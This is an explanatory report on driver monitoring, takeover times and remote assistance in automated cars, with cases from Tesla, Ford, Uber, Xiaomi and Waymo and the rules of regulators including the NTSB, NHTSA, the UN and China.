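The NTSB can only recommend changes. NHTSA can order recalls, and at the time of the hearing it had three investigations into BlueCruise pending.

### What the testers require

Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing programme, already sets stricter conditions for its top safety ratings. The NTSB compared the system in the two Fords with those conditions.

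| | 2022 Mach-E | Euro NCAP |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous off-road gaze before an alert | 5 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Repeated short glances | Not counted | Alert after a total of 10 seconds off the road within 30 seconds |
| Forward gaze that resets the count | 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Phone use | Not detected | Must be detected |

Euro NCAP's rule on repeated glances might have made a difference in San Antonio. The two long looks away from the road that set off Ford's alerts totaled at least 10 seconds within a 30-second period. A system that met the rule should have warned the driver about the accumulated time at least 8 seconds before impact, unless he had looked at the road for 2 full seconds in between. The available data don't show whether he did. Even with a warning, he might not have braked.

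IIHS published its own test procedure in March 2024. Testers check how accurately the car tracks the driver's head and eyes, whether it detects a phone-sized object in the driver's hands, and whether people can easily fool the steering-wheel sensor. The procedure focuses more than Euro NCAP's glance rules on what happens when a driver ignores every alert. For the best rating, the car must slow down, contact someone for help and prevent the driver from restarting the automation for the rest of the trip. The automation must also be unavailable if the driver has unfastened the seat belt or switched off emergency braking.

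When IIHS first applied the procedure, it rated none of the 14 systems "good" and 11 "poor", including BlueCruise and both of Tesla's. Consumer Reports also rates Level 2 systems, and its results for some of the same cars differ from IIHS's, so a buyer can't yet treat either rating as a measure of how well a car keeps its driver attentive.

Since July 2026, the European Union has required all new cars sold there to monitor the driver's gaze and warn of distraction, whether or not any automation is running. The United States has no equivalent rule, although NHTSA presented early results in November 2025 from research on testing such systems.

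### Tesla's recall and the inquiries that followed

In December 2023 Tesla recalled nearly all of its cars on US roads, about 2 million, because Autopilot, its Level 2 system, did not do enough to keep drivers attentive. Tesla issued a software update that made alerts more prominent and added checks when drivers use automatic steering away from motorways. The update also included "eventual suspension" of automatic steering for drivers who repeatedly fail to pay attention, according to the recall wording quoted by Teslarati.

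NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that Tesla had installed the update on 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled vehicles by January, or 98.8 percent. That figure does not measure whether drivers now watch the road. Within months of the update, NHTSA opened an inquiry, *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), into whether the new controls were adequate to address misuse, confusion about which mode the car was in, and use on unsuitable roads.

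In September 2026, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi wrote to the transportation secretary about Tesla drivers who appeared to be asleep. His letter, described in Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026), cited an NBC News count of 43 videos of such drivers, 17 of them from that year. He asked whether NHTSA had evaluated Tesla's safeguards when something obscures the cabin camera or the driver's eyes. Videos like these show that drivers can fall asleep with the system running, but not how often this happens.

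Separate inquiries concern Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's more capable system, which also responds to traffic signals and changes lanes but still requires the driver to supervise. In October 2025 NHTSA began investigating more than 50 reports of traffic violations, in a probe covering 2.9 million cars.

Another NHTSA inquiry concerns whether Tesla's FSD warns the driver, who acts as its backup, when its cameras cannot see well. FSD is supposed to recognise when glare or fog has degraded its view and then warn the driver. NHTSA suspects that it sometimes does neither, and linked nine crashes to the problem, one of them fatal. The agency was also reviewing six more, according to Just Auto, and in several crashes FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla's own analysis found that a later software update might have affected three of the nine. NHTSA opened the inquiry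 in October 2024 and upgraded it in March 2026 to an engineering analysis, which Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* says typically precedes a recall. The inquiry now covers 3.2 million cars.

In July, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asked Tesla for more data on whether FSD alerts drivers with enough time to respond. An attentive driver would usually see the fog too, but one who has learned to expect a warning may assume the car can handle the fog if no warning comes.

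The number of deaths under investigation keeps rising. ABC News' *Top auto regulator opens special probe* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened a special investigation in June 2026 after a Tesla using an automated driving feature hit a house in Texas at high speed and killed a 76-year-old woman inside. In November, Hill and Parkinson (2026) found further cases in federal filings, described in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*. Much of the detail in those filings is redacted. A report that a system was engaged doesn't establish that it caused the crash, and without reliable figures for the miles driven with each system, nobody can calculate a rate from these counts. The NTSB believes the federal database also misses crashes that carmakers never hear about.

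### A professional at the wheel: Tempe, 2018

Paying someone to supervise an automated car does not guarantee better supervision. Uber employed operators to sit behind the wheel of its experimental automated cars and intervene when necessary. On the night of March 18, 2018, one of these cars, a modified Volvo, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. In its 2019 report, the NTSB reconstructed what the car's software did.

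| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | It classifies her as an unknown object partly in the car's path and plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | It recognises a bicycle fully in the car's path and an imminent collision, but holds back from braking |
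| 0.2 | It starts to slow the car and sounds an alert |
| 0.02 | The operator turns the wheel, which switches the automation off |

The sensors detected Herzberg in good time. But whenever the software reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was crossing the road. It also made no allowance for pedestrians who cross away from a marked crossing.

Uber's engineers had programmed the one-second delay in emergency braking at 1.2 seconds because the system produced many false alarms. The delay was meant to give the software time to confirm the hazard and the operator time to take over. But the alert sounded only when the delay ended, so the operator had to notice the danger without help during that second.

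The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone. The cabin camera showed her looking down for about a third of the trip and for most of the last six seconds, and she looked up about one second before impact. The car was travelling at 44 mph and was about 110 metres from Herzberg when the radar first detected her. A driver who took 1.5 seconds to react and then braked hard would have needed a little under 60 metres to stop. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had enough time to react.

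Uber had made this more likely. It banned phones at the wheel and recorded its operators on camera, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. A few months before the crash, it had cut the crew of each car from two people to one. It had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving so that the two systems wouldn't interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash, and its system avoided the collision in 17.

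Uber had removed one layer of protection, delayed another and relied for the rest on an operator whose performance it did not check. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors. Prosecutors charged the operator but not the company (discussed in a later section). Before it resumed testing, Uber put a second person back in each car, began monitoring operators in real time, removed the one-second pause and left Volvo's braking switched on.

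### Which countermeasures work

Instructions alone seem to do very little. The San Antonio driver knew the limits of his system, and the Tempe operator knew her employer had banned phones.

Steering-wheel sensors are also a weak check. They register force, so they can miss a hand resting lightly on the wheel, and they don't track where the driver is looking. Before a fatal Tesla crash at Williston, Florida, in 2016, Autopilot ran for 37 minutes and detected force from the driver's hands for a total of 25 seconds. The NTSB then asked six carmakers for a better method. It considers Ford's combination of a camera and a steering sensor an improvement, despite its faults.

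There is better evidence that alerts change what drivers do. Alexandra Mueller and colleagues at IIHS followed Tesla drivers who were new to Autopilot and received a first hands-on-wheel warning every 3.2 miles on average, or about every three minutes at motorway speed. Over the following weeks, the drivers let far fewer of these warnings escalate. The researchers were cautious about this result because a driver can learn to nudge the wheel on time without watching the road more closely. A lockout gives drivers a stronger reason to respond to alerts, but if the car measures something other than attention, they can still respond without watching the road.

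Another approach is to leave the driver some of the work. In some cars the driver and the automation steer together, and the driver can make small corrections without switching the system off. These cars hold the centre of the lane less precisely, and research that the NTSB cites found that drivers can feel this and stay more engaged as a result. Only systems that require hands on the wheel have this benefit, so carmakers would have to give up the hands-free feature they sell.

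Mackworth's experiments suggest two further remedies. Half an hour of rest between half-hour watches prevented most of the decline, and so did telling volunteers after each signal whether they had caught it. Employers can schedule breaks for professional operators and review recordings with them. A private driver hardly ever gets such feedback, because the car seldom detects its own mistakes.

Carmakers can also reduce how much depends on the driver. Ford already restricts hands-free driving to mapped motorways, which the NTSB considers a real safeguard. A lower maximum speed would give both the driver and the emergency braking more time to respond. Hands-on BlueCruise works at up to 113 mph, which the NTSB calls "clearly excessive". The two Ford crashes were probably beyond what the cars' systems could handle, but a new federal standard for emergency braking covers situations like them.

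Even a perfect gaze camera would miss some drivers who are not ready to intervene. In 2018 Trent Victor and colleagues had 76 people supervise a highly reliable automated car on a test track for about half an hour, and then put a stationary car or a large bag in its path. Twenty-one of them crashed while looking at the obstacle. Reminders had kept their eyes on the road, and some had their hands on the wheel, but they had expected the car to handle the obstacle.

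## Handing control back to the driver in seconds

A Level 3 driver may be watching a film when the car issues a takeover request, and must then shift attention to the traffic and take control within the time budget. Level 2 drivers sometimes get similar alerts, usually with much less time to respond.

### The steps of a takeover

The driver first has to notice the request, which is usually a chime with a message on the display and sometimes a vibrating seat. The driver looks up at the road, puts down anything they were holding, and moves their hands to the wheel and a foot to the pedals. They then make their first input by steering, braking or pressing a button. Holding the car steadily in its lane takes longer, as does working out where the surrounding vehicles are and how fast they are moving.

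Tobias Vogelpohl and colleagues timed most of these steps in a simulator study for German insurers in 2016. Among heavily distracted drivers, 90 percent looked at the road within 3 to 4 seconds, had their hands and feet on the controls within 6 to 7, and switched off the automation within 7 to 8. But they took about 12 to 15 seconds to check a mirror and the speedometer. In an earlier simulator experiment, Natasha Merat and colleagues found that drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering.

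Most studies measure takeover time up to the driver's first input, which is easy to measure. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) explains that researchers usually define this input as turning the steering wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal by more than 10 percent. A startled driver can do either before understanding why the car issued a takeover request. Under this measure, a driver who swerves into an occupied lane after 1.5 seconds gets a better time than one who checks the mirror first.

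A fast takeover can be a bad sign. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) cites several experiments in which drivers who were short of time or mentally overloaded responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard.

### How long drivers take

Zhang and colleagues combined 129 experiments with 4,556 participants, which gave 520 average takeover times for different conditions. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. The slowest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so the drivers probably chose to take most of that time. People with more time often use it to check their mirrors or adjust their seat.

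The researchers also compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment, which is better evidence of cause and effect.

| Condition that lengthens a takeover | Average increase | Number of studies |
|---|---|---|
| A longer time budget | 1.35 seconds | More than five |
| A phone or other device in the driver's hands | 1.33 seconds | More than five |
| First takeover rather than second | 1.00 second | More than five |
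| A visual task with the hands free | 0.29 seconds | More than five |
| A visual request with no sound | 1.41 seconds | Five or fewer |
| Eyes closed before the request | 1.19 seconds | Five or fewer |
| Other traffic nearby | 0.49 seconds | Five or fewer |

Drivers holding a phone take about a second longer to regain control than drivers watching a mounted screen. This may be because they have to move their arms back to the wheel, which in one experiment took longer than noticing and understanding the request. Age had no consistent effect, even though older people have slower reflexes. Zhang and colleagues suggest that older drivers may compensate by being more cautious and less absorbed in other tasks.

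Liang and colleagues reviewed 100 articles to find out how much time a car should give its driver to take back control. Researchers often use a time budget of 7 seconds, but some have found that drivers given only that long are still poorly aware of the traffic. Recommended budgets range from 5 to 15 seconds in the studies the review tabulates. Of the nine that tested more than one budget, six recommended the longest. The recommendations may therefore depend as much on what the researchers tested as on what drivers need.

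In these studies, drivers took 2.65 seconds on average to make their first input, and the recommended budgets left another 6 seconds after that. The review calls this extra time the takeover buffer:

time budget = predicted takeover time + takeover buffer

Liang and colleagues want cars to adjust both terms to the driver and the situation. A driver holding a phone in heavy traffic would get an earlier request than an alert driver on an empty road. They also argue that a budget can be too long, since a driver who sees nothing wrong may take a very early request for a false alarm. They expect outcomes to improve and then slowly worsen as the budget grows, but nobody has measured this relationship.

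To do this, a car would have to predict how quickly its driver will respond before asking them to take over. The review classes using cameras for this as still "emerging". The car would also have to detect the problem early enough. At 130 km/h, a car travels 361 metres in 10 seconds, so it can give 10 seconds' warning of a blocked lane only if it detects the obstruction from at least that far away. Zhang and colleagues recommend working on longer-range sensors and communication between vehicles instead of new kinds of alert, which they expect to save little time.

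### What simulators leave out

Only 5 of the 129 experiments used a real car. People in a simulator know they can't get hurt, which may make them respond less urgently. But they also expect a test, as operators do in a plant drill, and 92 of the experiments tested the same people in more than one condition. Since people take over about one second faster the second time than the first, the published averages may underestimate how long a driver would take to respond to a first request after months of uneventful trips.

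The averages also leave out drivers who never responded, because they had no takeover time to record, even though a safety analyst would most want to know about them.

Liang and colleagues calculated a mean takeover time of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers in real cars, reported by four manufacturers. This is less than half the average in the experiments, but the drivers were trained testers whose job was to watch the road, so their times are weak evidence of how quickly someone watching a film would take over.

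In 2017, Alexander Eriksson, Victoria Banks and Neville Stanton asked 26 people in a simulator and 12 people in a Tesla on a public motorway to hand over control and take it back in response to non-urgent prompts. Drivers on the motorway were generally faster, but the pattern of results was similar in both settings.

Simulators are therefore probably better at showing what slows drivers down than at measuring exactly how long they take. Zhang and colleagues say that their results cannot show how likely a crash is or what time budget would be safe.

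### Why the slow tail matters more than the mean

Takeover times are skewed, like the diagnosis times in the nuclear example. Suppose they follow a lognormal distribution with a median of 2.5 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.5 on the logarithmic scale (figures invented for illustration). The share of drivers who respond too late is then:

share too late = 1 − Φ(ln(time budget ÷ 2.5) ÷ 0.5)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives the share of a bell curve below a given point. With a 4-second budget, the deadline is 0.94 standard deviations above the middle of the curve, and about 17 percent of drivers miss it. With a 10-second budget, the deadline is 2.77 standard deviations above the middle, and about 0.3 percent miss it. The mean takeover time is 2.8 seconds in both cases, well within either budget, so it does not reveal that drivers are about 60 times more likely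 to miss the 4-second deadline than the 10-second one.

Suppose a second group of drivers has the same mean but varies more, with a logarithmic standard deviation of 0.7. The median driver in this group is slightly faster, at 2.2 seconds, but about 1.6 percent of the group miss the 10-second deadline, more than five times the share in the first group.

Neither curve includes drivers who are asleep or unconscious. If 0.5 percent of drivers in the first group never responded, extending the time budget from 10 to 20 seconds would give nearly all the slow drivers enough time to take over, but the failure rate would still be about 0.5 percent. No budget is long enough for drivers who never respond, so a Level 3 car also has to be able to stop by itself.

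### What UN Regulation 157 requires

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the main international rules for Level 3 cars. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The original version allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h, and the version in force since January 2023 allows up to 130 km/h.

The regulation calls a takeover request a "transition demand". If the car knows in advance that it will have to hand over, for example at a motorway exit, it must make the request early enough to stop before that point if the driver does nothing. A car travelling at 130 km/h that waits 10 seconds and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared needs about 525 metres to stop. For something unexpected, such as roadworks or missing lane markings, the car must make the request as soon as it detects the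 problem.

The car keeps driving while it waits for the driver to take over. It must escalate the request within 4 seconds, and it must switch off any film or game on its built-in screens as soon as the request begins. It can't switch off a phone, which is the more serious distraction according to the takeover research. If the driver still hasn't taken over, the car starts a stopping manoeuvre, no earlier than 10 seconds after the request began.

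This 10-second minimum doesn't apply after a severe failure, such as a loss of power or a fault in the brakes, when the car may start to stop immediately. If a collision is imminent, even within those 10 seconds, the car must brake as hard as necessary or, where appropriate, steer around the obstacle, whether or not the driver has responded.

The car must also check that the driver is available to take over. It issues a takeover request if the driver leaves the seat for more than one second or unfastens the seat belt. It must detect at least two signs of availability, such as blinking, a deliberate head movement or use of the controls, within the last 30 seconds. If it doesn't, it gives a warning, and if the driver doesn't respond within 15 seconds, it issues a takeover request.

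If a driver fell asleep just after showing the required signs, the car might take 30 seconds to detect it, warn for 15 and then wait another 10 before starting to stop. That is 55 seconds, or about 2 kilometres at 130 km/h. The car drives itself throughout, so this is much less dangerous than a Level 2 driver falling asleep. However, the checks show only that a driver is probably awake, since someone engrossed in a film also blinks and moves their head.

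The handover also has safeguards. A driver can't switch the system off by accidentally pressing a button, and must be holding the steering wheel when it switches off. If the driver responds to a request only by taking the wheel, the car must also confirm that the driver is attentive, for example by checking that they are looking at the road or the mirrors. This prevents some takeovers by people who have not looked up, but understanding the traffic takes much longer than glancing at the road.

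### Which Level 3 cars remain

Few people can buy a car that works this way. Only BMW and Mercedes-Benz had offered Level 3 in Germany, and both withdrew it in 2026, according to heise's *Autonomous Driving*. BMW had charged an extra €6,000 for its system in the 7 Series, which worked at up to 60 km/h. BMW said it dropped the system partly because of limited customer benefit and a lack of demand. Mercedes' Drive Pilot worked at up to 95 km/h, according to electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026). InsideEVs reports that it was the only system certified for Level 3 in the United States.

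Both companies now offer more capable Level 2 systems instead. Mercedes' new one can drive from door to door in a city, but DeMattia notes in *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027* that the driver must supervise it the whole way. It does more of the driving than Drive Pilot did, and on more kinds of road, but the driver is no longer allowed to look away. WardsAuto reports that Mercedes is still developing a Level 3 system, for speeds of up to 81 mph (130 km/h).

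China is slowly moving in the other direction. In December 2025 its industry ministry approved its first two Level 3 models, from Changan's Deepal brand and BAIC's Arcfox. The Deepal may drive itself at up to 50 km/h in congestion in Chongqing and the Arcfox at up to 80 km/h on certain roads in Beijing, according to AI透视镜 (2026), a column on the Chinese portal Sina. Private buyers can't get either car, because designated companies run them as a pilot project. Xinhua's *Chinese smart cars accelerate from test track to commercial competition* (2026) reports that the Arcfox fleet had covered more than 150,000 km by mid-October, but that is a short distance for judging how well rare takeovers go.

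The ministry is working on a second batch of approvals, according to Global Times' *Volkswagen secures L3 testing permit as China-Germany auto innovation co-op grows* (2026). BYD also has permission to test Level 3 cars at up to 120 km/h, according to TechNode's *BYD secures permit for Level 3 driving tests at 120 km/h* (2026), but a test permit doesn't allow it to sell them.

### The Xiaomi crash of March 2025

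On the night of March 29, 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 hit a concrete barrier post on a motorway in Anhui province, China, killing the three people in it. Roadworks had closed the car's side of the road, and barriers diverted traffic onto the other side. The car was using Xiaomi's navigation assistant, which steers, changes lanes and follows a route. It is a Level 2 system, so the driver was supposed to be watching the road throughout.

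Three days later, Xiaomi published a timeline from the car's log.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 22:27:17 | The driver is using the assistant at 116 km/h |
| 22:28:17 | The car issues a mild distraction alert |
| 22:36:48 | The car warns the driver to hold the wheel |
| 22:44:24 | The car warns of an obstacle ahead and starts to slow down |
| 22:44:25 | The driver takes over, turns the wheel 22 degrees to the left and presses the brake pedal 31 percent of the way |
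| 22:44:26 | The wheel is 1 degree to the right and the brake pedal is at 38 percent |
| 22:44:26 to 22:44:28 | The car hits the barrier, with a last confirmed speed of about 97 km/h |

News reports gave different figures for how long the driver had before the collision, partly because some counted from the warning and others from the takeover. According to Xiaomi's log, the collision came 2 to 4 seconds after the warning and 1 to 3 seconds after the takeover.

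The driver responded in about one second, faster than in almost any of the experiments. But at the speeds in the log, the car covered only about 60 to 120 metres between the warning and the impact. A driver who reacted in one second and then braked as hard as possible on a dry road would have needed about 97 metres to stop, including 32 metres before the brakes took effect. There was just enough room if the driver had the full 4 seconds, but with only 2 seconds, even perfect braking would have reduced the impact speed only to about 90 km/h.

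The driver did not brake that hard, and the car lost only 19 km/h. One would expect this from someone who has made a first input but is still working out what is happening. In that second, the driver had to recognise the barriers in the dark, notice that the lane was closed and choose between braking and steering. With a 10-second budget, the driver would have had more than 320 metres.

An attentive driver might have seen the roadworks before the car detected them, and the two earlier alerts suggest that this driver's attention had lapsed at least briefly. But the second alert came more than seven minutes before the crash, and the published timeline doesn't show where the driver was looking in the final seconds. Xiaomi also said the car's emergency braking did not respond to obstacles such as traffic cones and water-filled barriers, so the driver could not rely on it as a backup at roadworks.

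### China's rules for driver assistance

Less than three weeks after the crash, China's industry ministry called in carmakers and told them to stop using terms such as "autonomous driving" and "smart driving" in advertisements for Level 2 cars. It also restricted their use of software updates to test unfinished features on customers.

A mandatory standard for Level 2 systems, GB 47955-2026, followed. It applies from January 1, 2027 to new models seeking approval, according to Gasgoo's *Mandatory NOA Standards Loom* (2026). Cars must monitor their drivers, escalate warnings in stages, lock the system for at least 30 minutes after repeated violations and record data about how it was used. Navigation systems like Xiaomi's may not change lanes across a solid line, and they must hand control back before intersections. The standard makes the driver responsible at all times, much as the United Nations'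 Regulation 171 on driver assistance does, but the ministry describes the Chinese monitoring requirements as stricter.

The rules affect many people. About 61 million cars in China had Level 2 systems by August 2026, and 15 million of those could follow a route, as the SU7 did.

It is hard to say whether the standard would have prevented the Anhui crash. Two alerts in 17 minutes might not have been enough to trigger a lockout, and better driver monitoring doesn't give a driver more time to react once the car detects a barrier. The car has to detect the barrier sooner. The standard's new test-track scenarios could push carmakers to improve detection, depending on which obstacles the tests include and how fast the cars have to drive.

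China has also written a separate standard, GB 44721-2026, for Level 3 and 4 cars, which do not need constant supervision. It includes rules on how the car and the driver interact, and takes effect on July 1, 2027, according to TechNode's *China makes mandatory L3/L4 autonomous-driving standard public* (2026).

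## Remote staff who help driverless cars

A Level 4 car has no driver to take over, so when its software can't decide what to do, it contacts a person in an office that may be thousands of miles away. Much of what outsiders know about this work comes from Edward Markey, a US senator from Massachusetts, who questioned seven companies in February 2026: Waymo, Tesla, Zoox, Motional, May Mobility, Nuro and the truck company Aurora. His office reported in *Remote Back Seat Operators* that all seven rely on remote staff to some extent.

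### From question to answer

The companies' replies describe similar procedures. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) compares Aurora's remote staff to the dispatchers who advise human truck drivers. The staff supply information or a suggestion, and the truck's software decides what to do with it.

A driverless car sends a request to a remote agent when it encounters something ambiguous, such as an unusual road closure. Motional's cars come to a safe stop, then send the agent the details of the scene and a proposed plan. A Waymo car stays in control while it waits for an answer, and it may send a request even when its software has high enough confidence to proceed without one.

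Waymo's system matches each request for help with an available agent who has passed a test for that type of task. Tasks range from simple ones, such as checking whether the cabin is clean, to suggesting a path around an obstacle. The agent looks at the scene through the car's cameras. Zoox's staff can also hear what the car's microphones pick up and see the car's planned next move.

The agent then answers the question, approves the car's plan or proposes another. For example, if traffic has blocked a pick-up area, a Motional agent might suggest two lane changes in a row to get past it.

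Before following a suggestion, the car checks it against its own sensor readings. Waymo's reply to Markey describes a car that detected a cyclist about to enter the suggested route and waited until the road was clear before moving. If the agent can't solve the problem remotely, the company may send someone to the car.

Waymo says the average time between a request and the advice is "a matter of seconds", including the time the agent needs to look and respond. The software resolves most requests itself before an agent gives advice. After advising a car, the agent returns to a general pool and may get the next request from a different car in a different city.

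These agents are in the loop only when a car requests their help. They are not on the loop, because Waymo doesn't ask them to watch the cars. They can therefore help with problems that the software detects, but they have no chance to correct a mistake that it makes with high confidence.

### Why companies keep people out of split-second decisions

SAE International calls this kind of help remote assistance and distinguishes it from remote driving, in which a person elsewhere steers, brakes or accelerates the vehicle. Six of the seven companies say their staff can't drive the vehicles remotely. Tesla allows it as a last resort. An operator can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph. Tesla says this lets it move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to arrive.

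Waymo has a similar tool for cars that stop partly on the shoulder of a fast road. A specially trained agent can prompt the car to move forward at 2 mph, at a fixed steering angle, until it is out of the traffic lane. As of February 2026, Waymo had never used the tool outside training.

The low speed limits make sense because video and commands take time to travel. Waymo's median delay in each direction is about 150 milliseconds for agents in the United States and 250 for agents abroad. If a driver sitting in a car at 35 mph takes 1.5 seconds to react to a pedestrian stepping out, the car travels 23 metres before the driver touches the brake. With the same reaction time, the delays in both directions would add about 5 metres for a remote driver in the United States and 8 metres for one abroad. At 10 mph, even the longer delay adds only about 2 metres.

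A remote agent also starts without knowing what is happening around the car. Level 3 drivers, who have at least been sitting in the car, need several seconds to understand the traffic after a takeover request. An agent who has just been helping another car would probably need longer. Waymo therefore leaves all collision avoidance, including emergency braking and steering, to the car.

A collision in Santa Monica, California, in January 2026 shows how the car and remote staff divide the work. A Waymo car travelling at 17 mph near a primary school braked but still hit a child, who had minor injuries. The car kept braking and stopped in its lane almost immediately. A remote agent in Michigan then called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, where it stayed until the police arrived, according to the NTSB. No agent could have responded in time to prevent the collision,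 but a person was well suited to making the call and choosing where the car should wait.

A driverless car must stay safe even if remote staff never respond. Aurora requires its trucks to be able to manage without a response, for example by pulling off the motorway. Waymo, Motional, Nuro and Zoox say their cars can stop safely if the connection fails.

### What the companies disclose

As of February 17, 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). That is one agent for about 43 cars, although not every car is on the road at once. About half of the agents worked in Arizona and Michigan, and the rest worked in the Philippines.

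By October, the fleet had grown to 4,000 cars, and Waymo planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). At February's ratio, 20,000 cars would need about 470 agents on duty. Waymo expects to need fewer agents per car because, it says, software improvements have "materially reduced" the number of requests per mile.

Outsiders cannot check this because all seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their staff intervene. Waymo called the number a trade secret and argued that it reveals little because the software resolves most requests before an agent responds. But Waymo tracks requests by city and time of day to decide how many agents it needs.

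The staffing figures don't show how often the cars get help either. If 70 agents worked without a pause and took 30 seconds over each request (an invented figure), they could answer about 1.4 million a week. Waymo's cars were driving 4 million miles a week, so they could have been getting an answer every 3 miles or every 3,000.

Motional disclosed that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 percent of its remote interactions in 2022, but only about 6 percent by early 2026. This suggests that its cars have become much better at getting around such obstacles, but these percentages don't show whether the cars now ask for help less often overall.

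The companies were more open about delays and remote driving.

| Company | One-way delay | Can staff drive the vehicle remotely? |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 150 ms to US staff, 250 ms to staff abroad | No, apart from the 2 mph tool |
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 ms, 500 ms at worst | No |
| Nuro | 200 ms | No |
| Motional | 300 ms from car to agent, 80 ms back | No |
| Zoox | 333 ms at worst | No |
| Tesla | Not disclosed | Yes, at up to 10 mph |
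| Aurora | Not disclosed | No |

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey argues that these delays are a serious danger because every millisecond counts when a car needs guidance in a dangerous situation. Its report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established what delay would make remote assistance dangerous. An extra tenth of a second makes little difference to an answer that takes several seconds anyway, as long as the car can wait for it.

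Markey also objects to Waymo's use of staff abroad, who hold local driving licences rather than American ones. Waymo replies that it trains them on local road rules and reserves the most complex work, such as handling collisions, for a team in the United States.

His complaint about secrecy is stronger, because a company that won't say how often its cars need help is asking the public to accept that the cars would cope without help.

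Waymo paid the certification company TÜV SÜD to audit its remote assistance work. In 2025 TÜV SÜD spent several days at one of Waymo's remote assistance centres and confirmed that the work followed the industry's best practice and did not amount to remote driving. Waymo's account of the audit doesn't include how often agents give a wrong answer, which is the most useful figure for a risk analyst.

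Working conditions vary too. Aurora's staff work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility requires a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Waymo lets agents log out whenever they are tired. It withdraws their certification as soon as they make a mistake and retrains them before they return. Because the car alerts them, remote agents don't have to search for rare signals as Mackworth's volunteers did, but they have to judge an unfamiliar scene within seconds, many times a shift.

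### The school bus in Austin

Just before 8 a.m. on January 12, 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out, so Texas law required drivers in both directions to wait. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped.

The car then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out.

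This sequence comes from the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account based partly on video. It happened in daylight on a clear, dry morning, and there was no crash. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo car moved off. The account doesn't explain why the agent got the answer wrong.

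The agent was working in Michigan, so distance to the Philippines can't explain the mistake. Markey asks in his report whether a slow connection gave the agent outdated images, but the stop arms were extended the whole time, so an image from half a second earlier would have shown much the same scene.

All seven companies told Markey that their vehicles would not follow unsafe advice. In Waymo's example, the agent proposes a path, the sensors detect a cyclist about to enter it, and the car waits. In Austin, the agent answered a factual question instead of proposing a path. The car had asked because its software was uncertain of the answer, so it had no firm finding of its own with which to overrule the agent. Once it treated the signals as inactive, the road ahead may well have looked clear. Checking for obstacles can't reveal that a car has misunderstood which traffic rule applies.

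Some invented numbers show why a car might accept such an answer. Suppose the software puts the chance that the signals are active at 70 percent, and agents answer this kind of question wrongly 2 percent of the time. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is:

(0.7 × 0.02) ÷ (0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.98) ≈ 0.045

A single "No" from a fairly reliable agent has cut the estimate from 70 percent to 4.5 percent. If the car may proceed when the estimate is below 5 percent, it drives past the bus, but if the limit is 1 percent, it waits or asks a second agent. A second "No" would reduce the estimate to about 0.1 percent, but only if the two agents' mistakes were independent, which is doubtful when both see the same pictures. Waymo has not published how its software weighs an agent's answer, so the real calculation may be quite different.

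The right limit depends on how much harm each mistake could do. A car that passes a loading bus may hit a child, whereas waiting unnecessarily for a parked bus delays the traffic behind the car for a few minutes. This is a reason to require much stronger evidence for moving off than for staying put.

In Austin, the car had already made the correct decision before remote staff answered, and their wrong answer led it to commit a violation. This differs from the usual failure of a protection layer, which leaves a hazard uncorrected. An analyst who counts remote staff as a safeguard should therefore also count their wrong answers as a possible cause of accidents.

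### The software fault and the federal inquiries

Most public discussion of Waymo and school buses concerns a different fault, which began in the software. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo programs its cars to avoid getting in the way of buses and other priority vehicles. An update it rolled out widely in September 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. Some cars then stopped for a school bus, wrongly calculated that they were obstructing it or another priority vehicle, and drove on.

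Waymo installed a correction on all affected cars by November 17 and recalled the old software in December. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles and listed 12 traffic citations but no collisions. The recall report describes the cars making this mistake by themselves and doesn't mention any request to a remote agent. Remote assistance offers no protection against errors like this, because nothing prompts the car to request help once its software has calculated that it should move.

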